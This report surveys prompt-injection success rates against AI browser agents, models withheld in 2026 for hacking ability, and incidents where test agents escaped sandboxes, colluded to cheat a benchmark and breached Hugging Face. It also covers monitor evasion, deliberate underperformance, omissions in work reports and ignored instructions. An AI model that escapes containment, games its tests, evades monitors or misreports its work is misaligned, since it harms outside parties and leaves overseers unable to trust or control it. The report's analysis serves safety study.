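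**Activity monitoring.** A second model can monitor the screen and pause the agent when it detects a possible attack. Operator's monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted prompt injections and wrongly flagged about one ordinary screen in 300. OpenAI had raised the detection rate from 79% in a single day, after red teamers found new attacks. The 79% rate is probably a better guide to how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar attacks.

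### How often attacks succeed

In August 2025, Anthropic offered its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers and reported testing it on 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a message from the user's employer led the agent to delete the user's emails.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". The tests used a mode that Anthropic did not recommend, in which the agent acted without asking for confirmation, so people who kept the confirmations faced a lower risk. His objection still applies to anyone who used that mode, because an attacker can repeat any attack that works.

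By November, an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques succeeded only 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, according to Anthropic. In 2026 the company tested the same model again, this time with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives these results, which count only attacks that actually reached the model:

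| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (the best available in November 2025) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

The November safeguards, which had seemed to limit attackers to a 1.4% success rate, hardly helped against better attackers. Anthropic had also changed some test settings, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the difference. A low success rate therefore depends as much on the attacks in the test as on the product. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same attacks.

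Anthropic used these results to justify opening the product to all paying customers. It had spent about a year testing and strengthening its defences before this general launch, which is good evidence that developers do not always release products before working on their security. But a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) now approves most actions in place of the user, unless the user turns this off, so fewer people will be watching if the classifier fails.

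#### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts changes the result greatly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack broke through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports actual rates of 33.6% and 63%. Attempts were evidently not independent, and some situations withstood repeated attacks, but an attacker who made a hundred attempts still succeeded more often than not.

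A model's vulnerability also depends on the product around it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts led to a breach 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that quoted only the coding result would lead users of a browser agent to underestimate their risk.

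#### Comparing developers

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also compares several companies' models on one of Gray Swan's tests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's finding that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in publishing this comparison, though an outside firm designed the test. If the figures are right, much better resistance to prompt injection was achievable by the summer of 2026, and other developers were offering models without it.

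OpenAI reported in August 2026 that, in its own tests, attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates differ from Gray Swan's but don't contradict them, because the attacks and the number of attempts were different. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that when OpenAI's automated attacker tried its methods on a vending-machine agent in the company's office, the agent offered an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

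The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the model's browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios resemble real attacks and are independent, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company had trained an automated attacker that found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser's agent. In a demonstration, the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a more resistant model, but they had already been using the vulnerable one.

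### Recorded harms

ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. They include deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. OpenAI has separately disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

These records show that agents have deleted data and sent it where it shouldn't go, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many failures went unreported. The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's disclosure contains 53 cases, more than the Vienna database has entries, and a database could reasonably count it as one incident or as 53.

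Some harms are easier to notice than others. A company will notice that its database is gone, but a person whose email address has leaked may see only more spam and would have little reason to suspect an agent. A low count of successful injections is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. Also, not every recorded incident is evidence against internet access in public products. An agent can delete local files without a connection, and some of the best-known cases of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

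Developers can measure the risk better than outsiders can. Anthropic, for example, adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to the library it uses for training. If companies published how many such attacks succeeded and how many tasks their agents had run, outsiders could estimate the rate of successful attacks in ordinary use.

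## Models held back or restricted in 2026

About a year before they withheld any of the models in this section, Anthropic and OpenAI began adding safeguards against dangers they had not confirmed. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 on the third of its four risk levels, higher than any of its earlier models, and added safeguards to match, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025). Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that in December of that year OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, adding several layers of protection and setting up an advisory council that would include experienced cyber defenders. Customers still got these models, but in April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept a model from the public.

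### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into software. R&D World (2026) reports that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, combined them into larger attacks, and wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) on its own. Anthropic gave it only to about 50 approved security partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

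The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, attackers have the easier job, because one unrepaired flaw may be enough to break in, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

The partners' first-month results suggest that the head start was worth having. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team judged the model's false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Across all the partners, Mythos Preview flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about.

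Mozilla's figure is the strongest of these because its engineers accepted the flaws as real and fixed them. The total of 10,000 counts what the model flagged, so it may include false alarms. It still comes to about 200 reported serious flaws per partner, and somebody had to check each one, then fix the real ones and test the fixes. A month of searching could easily create many months of work, and users aren't protected until they install the fixes.

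Anthropic had better grounds for holding back Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was guessing at how people might misuse its model, whereas the Glasswing partners could count the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. In April 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. That month it also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns.

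### The June release and the suspension

In June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Access then stopped for about 18 days because the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Access returned after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

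The suspension is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's own caution, but it suggests that the government could stop a model that was already on sale. The measure was binding, unlike the executive order of 2 June, which only asks developers to let the government examine certain models early. But the government acted only after customers had the model. Because the two sides settled the matter informally, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was safer when it came back or whether officials had changed their minds.

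Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's September launch, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserved the versions of their models best at hacking for vetted users. Anthropic did so through Glasswing. The companies deliberately sold businesses products that were a step behind what they knew their models could do.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. On 3 September, 27 days after the warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and began to release it.

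OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the level means GPT-6 Astra can, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. That is close to the description of the model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted what people could do with it. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model still does defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems. Vetted specialists were to face fewer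 restrictions over time through the Daybreak programme.

This protection is weaker than the one Anthropic used in April, when criminals without access to Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all. A criminal with an Astra subscription can use a model that has the dangerous ability, and only has to get past its refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI reported that Astra was much harder to jailbreak (to prompt into ignoring its safety training) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had trained Astra to refuse more when a user had been flagged as high-risk. These are improvements, but the safety of the release depends on the protections continuing to work against everyone who tries to get past them.

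OpenAI also tested whether a model would overstep its permitted limits to complete a difficult or impossible task, without a criminal directing it. It based the test on the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra overstepped in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was also flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended.

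Fewer flags are good news only if the monitors still catch as much as before. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that Astra controlled this text better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it also evaded the monitors in some sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had found no evidence that the model hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text.

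Astra may behave better than Sol and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves. A test that scores actions, such as whether the model exceeded its permitted limits, is less vulnerable to this problem than one that depends on reading the model's reasoning. But neither test helps much if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

Less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it held the model back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling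 users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI's decision not to sell Astra is among the best evidence against the claim that developers release whatever they build. Astra was a newer version of its flagship model, and Anthropic was a close competitor, but OpenAI still held the model back because of how it behaved. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the same series, so the decision evidently concerned Astra in particular. Exame (2026) describes a document of 18 November in which OpenAI said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria.

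GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision to hold back its predecessor. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and evaluation. It also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group at launch. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

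What changed in the model itself is harder to establish. The highlights of the system card compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. They do bear on both of the reasons for holding it back:

| Reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Didn't stay reliably within its scope and authorisation | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly those of work done as an agent |
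| Didn't communicate well enough about the work it had done | Worse in one respect: more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work |

GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on both counts. But on the second, the model OpenAI released was worse in one respect than the version already on sale. A pass mark published in advance would let outsiders tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had lowered its requirements.

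OpenAI reported other regressions too. The new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, so the company made it refuse more high-risk requests, which Zvi thinks solved part of the problem. The model was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. It was also the first model OpenAI had released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research.

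Zvi argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign, since a model that recognises more tests could earn the same score while behaving worse elsewhere. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline at the High level, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. But OpenAI and Sequitur may have measured different skills, and his explanation would need evidence that the model did better when it had no sign of being tested.

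### Models that may never be released

A week after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their newest models might be too dangerous ever to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article's more than two dozen sources saw a growing gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. The unreleased models reportedly surpass every public one in mathematics, science and AI research.

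Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can reward a model for passing a test by cheating, and a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. The second is that the most advanced internal models reportedly conceal their reasoning and offer explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that a researcher told Axios that models smarter than humans would be able to "trick us successfully". Most current methods of control would then stop being useful.

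Some of the employees believed the faults could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which the public would get the models' abilities only through limited products for business, science and mathematics.

These are anonymous opinions about models that outsiders can't examine, and the people most worried may have been the most willing to talk. But what OpenAI has published about Astra's monitoring is consistent with them, and both companies told Axios that safety could delay releases. Neither has announced that it will withhold its whole next generation of models. OpenAI was still launching products on 23 November, the day before the report, when it began to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

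Anthropic said in reply to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model stops the public from misusing it, but employees can still give it tools and tasks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release played a major part in the Hugging Face breach. If the danger comes from actions a model takes without being told to, controls on training and internal use matter more than the launch date.

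### How much the restrictions achieved

A sceptic could say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerated the danger because a frightening model attracts attention and investors. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut and OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Jensen Huang has called such fears a distraction, although he also said the labs would have to be shut down if their models proved unsafe. He too has a financial interest, as chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs.

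Mozilla's 271 repairs suggest that Mythos Preview found real flaws, since Mozilla had little reason to invent flaws in its own browser. Cheaper models might have found many of the same ones, which could be tested by giving several models the same code, tools and budget. The outside evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. According to Zvi, the British government's AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier for hacking, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

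The companies may well have enjoyed the attention, but some of their actions would also be odd as advertising. Telling business customers that a model doesn't stay within its authorisation is likely to discourage them from buying the next one. The precautions also take computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% more, relative to the work it monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

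The restrictions were also short. The public got a model of the Mythos class after about two months. Because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers waited 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023, so OpenAI's customers waited less than a month longer than the 2026 median and less than half as long as the 2023 one. Two months gave Mozilla enough time to repair hundreds of flaws, but probably didn't give 50 partners enough time to repair 10,000. That is a good reason to keep the full hacking ability restricted after the public launch, as the companies did.

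A more serious weakness is that the companies made nearly all of these decisions alone. Anthropic chose who would join Glasswing. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged that Astra met it, designed the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. At the same time, it was preparing a new version of the framework that contained the definition. The exception was the June suspension, which came after release. A company deciding alone could also release a model without waiting, especially if it thinks a competitor won't wait.

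InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability limits that a company could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, but they did not say who would enforce them. They favour basing the limits on how well a model predicts text, but this measure is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values. OpenAI has promised to work on industry standards with or without government support, but a company can still abandon a voluntary standard when waiting puts it at a disadvantage.

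Even a company that waits can't control open-weight models. Let $R$ be the time for which a developer restricts an ability, and $L$ the time until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Defenders then have a head start of at most

$$H = \min(R, L).$$

If open-weight models follow about four months behind, restricting Mythos Preview for a year would give defenders only about four months before an open-weight model caught up. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) for its open-weight V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, about 34 times as much. That difference matters to an attacker who wants to run many copies of a model.

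However, the lag may be longer for hacking than for general ability. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World in June that small models could not yet find vulnerabilities independently. His remark does not cover the larger open-weight models. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because competitors have fewer of its answers to train their own models on.

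Even a four-month head start has lasting value in software, because the flaws Mozilla repaired stay repaired no matter who gets a similar model next. There is no equivalent fix if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the human body can't be patched like software, and vaccines and other defences usually take longer than four months to prepare. Temporary restriction is therefore a much better answer to the cyber risk that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview than to the biological risk that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-Rosalind.

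## Incidents in testing and training before release

Keeping a model from the public doesn't protect outsiders if the model can reach their computers while the company is still training or testing it. METR warned of harm before release in January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, and METR described three ways this could happen:

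- Thieves could steal the weights and misuse the model.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could pursue goals its developer never intended, during training or internal use.

A test shortly before launch comes too late for any of these. METR therefore asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test it for dangerous capabilities before its use spreads inside the company. It also wanted better security for the weights, monitoring of internal use, disclosure of dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR still considered pre-release tests necessary.

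### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must turn a real software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past this isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them. They also used that software to post messages to one another.

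Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

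The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test, might host material about ExploitGym. Many of them were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They then tried to make their cheating look legitimate, because they expected the automatic scorer to reject it. In their written reasoning, their most common purpose for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack didn't improve their results.

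One agent wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and declined to join. OpenAI found that its own training may have encouraged the others. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

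Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. The agents were looking for help with a test, and an attacker who wanted to sabotage Hugging Face could have done much more damage with the same access.

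### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, and the models refused less than usual. This was reasonable because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The agents also lacked the products' standard instructions and automatic review of actions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A model under test can therefore be more dangerous than the same model in a public product.

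The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. In July, OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought and flagged dangerous behaviour. It used them on most of its internal programming agents but not on this test. A monitor doesn't make a model refuse, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured the model's full ability. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI hadn't promised to monitor every test, so it broke no commitment by leaving this one unmonitored.

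### Who discovered the breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the attackers out without OpenAI's help. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, which did not yet know whose system it was. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

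OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The company discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The first announcement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) initially called the stronger of the two models "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In August the company disclosed that the trouble had begun in May. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows how many chances it had missed:

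- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software that hosted the message board. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
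- **8 July:** agents were on the internet again.

The clearest missed opportunity was the decision of 27 June, when staff had identified the cause and could have stopped the test two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The managers who dealt with the July outage didn't grasp the importance of the message board, although others in the company had known about it since May. OpenAI said in its blog post that some of the early signs "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

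Outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of this part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the company's response. However, OpenAI had little to gain by falsely claiming that it had ignored warnings.

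### Agents that escaped and agents that were already online

Other organisations soon found incidents of their own. In several cases the agent didn't have to escape, because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes cases at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI (2026) describes two more, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers.

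| Incident | Access to the internet | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Blocked, but agents got past the barrier | Breach of Hugging Face |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Restricted, but the model got past the barrier | Copied test answers from GitHub |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Left on by mistake at a testing partner | Breaches of three companies |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Left on through a similar mistake | Breach of one company |
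| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Left on by mistake | Attack on a real website |
| AI Security Institute's test | Switched on deliberately | 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol |

Testers at Irregular asked models to attack a fictional target and incorrectly told them that they had no internet access. The target's name happened to match a real web address, so a model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. The incident is weak evidence of whether the model would knowingly attack an outsider, because it was following instructions and the testers had given it false information. The model used a basic security flaw and did not have to escape from its test environment.

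The Hugging Face breach is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than Irregular's accident, because some agents wrote that they were attacking another company and that this was probably unauthorised, then carried on. It also shows greater ability, since the agents had to find new flaws to get out. A developer can prevent an accident like Irregular's by checking the network connection before a test, but preventing another Hugging Face breach requires a barrier that can withstand a capable attacker working from inside.

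The AI Security Institute's test falls between these cases. To make conditions realistic, the institute let the agents download tools from the internet. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could do elsewhere online. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside providers. The institute considered this unauthorised but acknowledged that its instructions may have contributed. It started the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

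Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one case per 47,000 runs. That low rate is only partly reassuring because the company runs so many tests. The rate also understates the risk for agents with an internet connection, because it includes runs in which the agent couldn't have reached outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breaches only from Anthropic, so there may be other victims who don't know they were breached.

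Government bodies are at risk as well as technology companies. OpenAI's agents reportedly also hacked an Australian government website. By late October, Anthropic had disclosed unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations, including US government websites. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the White House responded with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

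The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Companies that disclosed breaches may have searched harder for them, so the fact that a developer has disclosed none is weak evidence that its tests were safe.

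### Whether the incidents support METR

METR was right that a model could harm outsiders before release by acting in ways its developer never intended. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never going to be released publicly, so a rule requiring testing only before release might never have applied to it.

An earlier case at OpenAI supports METR's position on internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company suspended access and designed new tests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on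 GitHub. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks later, and in the meantime publicised the model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning it. That omission is a good argument for the disclosure METR had asked for.

But the incidents also point to a risk in METR's advice to test models earlier. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards off, as such tests usually require. If a developer runs the test three months earlier without improving the sandbox, the same harm may simply happen sooner. METR's recommendation to monitor models inside the company addresses this risk better.

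The cases in which testers left a connection on by mistake support METR's argument less directly. They show that harm can occur before release, but a model that attacks the wrong website because of a faulty test isn't clearly pursuing a goal of its own. None of these incidents involved a thief or a malicious employee, so they don't test METR's other two warnings.

### The pauses in training

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then allowed work to resume case by case. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was partial; Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*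 (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June could not have let the test continue just because they saw no need to stop it.

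The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October. Both pauses delayed the company's work, which is evidence of restraint, but both came after a model had got onto the internet. The second came only a month after OpenAI had described how it was strengthening its isolation.

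On 23 October OpenAI went further, saying it would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Cutting Off Internet Access For Frontier Model Training*). The models now practise searching and reading on a large stored copy of web content, so they don't affect anyone's website. OpenAI said its alignment research, monitoring and security were not yet good enough to justify live access, and that the restriction would remain until they improved.

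OpenAI had tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to break through them. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, some escaped their sandboxes and others found ways to communicate between isolated machines. OpenAI corrected the flaws and said its monitoring now caught every attempt, though it expected stronger models to find unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has also disabled live web access, though for internal evaluations.

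### The argument over disconnection

The main argument for disconnection is that testing can put outsiders at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI, compared the Hugging Face breach to a new aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto "people who weren't even passengers". Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could do nothing to make it safer.

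An open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. If a model stays connected, the signatories want its permissions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour. They also call for an international body to set standards for containment, and for organisations to record and publish failures.

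Adler himself has doubts about full physical disconnection (air-gapping). He has said it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. In September an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote that people who ask why the company can't simply unplug its models misunderstand how developers train and test them. But the engineer also called secure sandboxing a tractable problem, so the objection is to the idea that isolation is easy. OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

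The drawbacks of disconnecting a model from the internet vary with the work. A hacking test against a simulated target doesn't need live internet, and testers can copy the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand, at some loss of realism, so it is reasonable to require disconnection by default for such tests. The drawbacks are greater when a developer wants to teach a model to browse, because a stored copy of the web goes out of date and can't fully reproduce how a live site responds. Disconnection also postpones part of the risk. A model that never uses the live internet in training may first do so in internal use or in a public product, where it needs the protections that developers use for their customers' agents.

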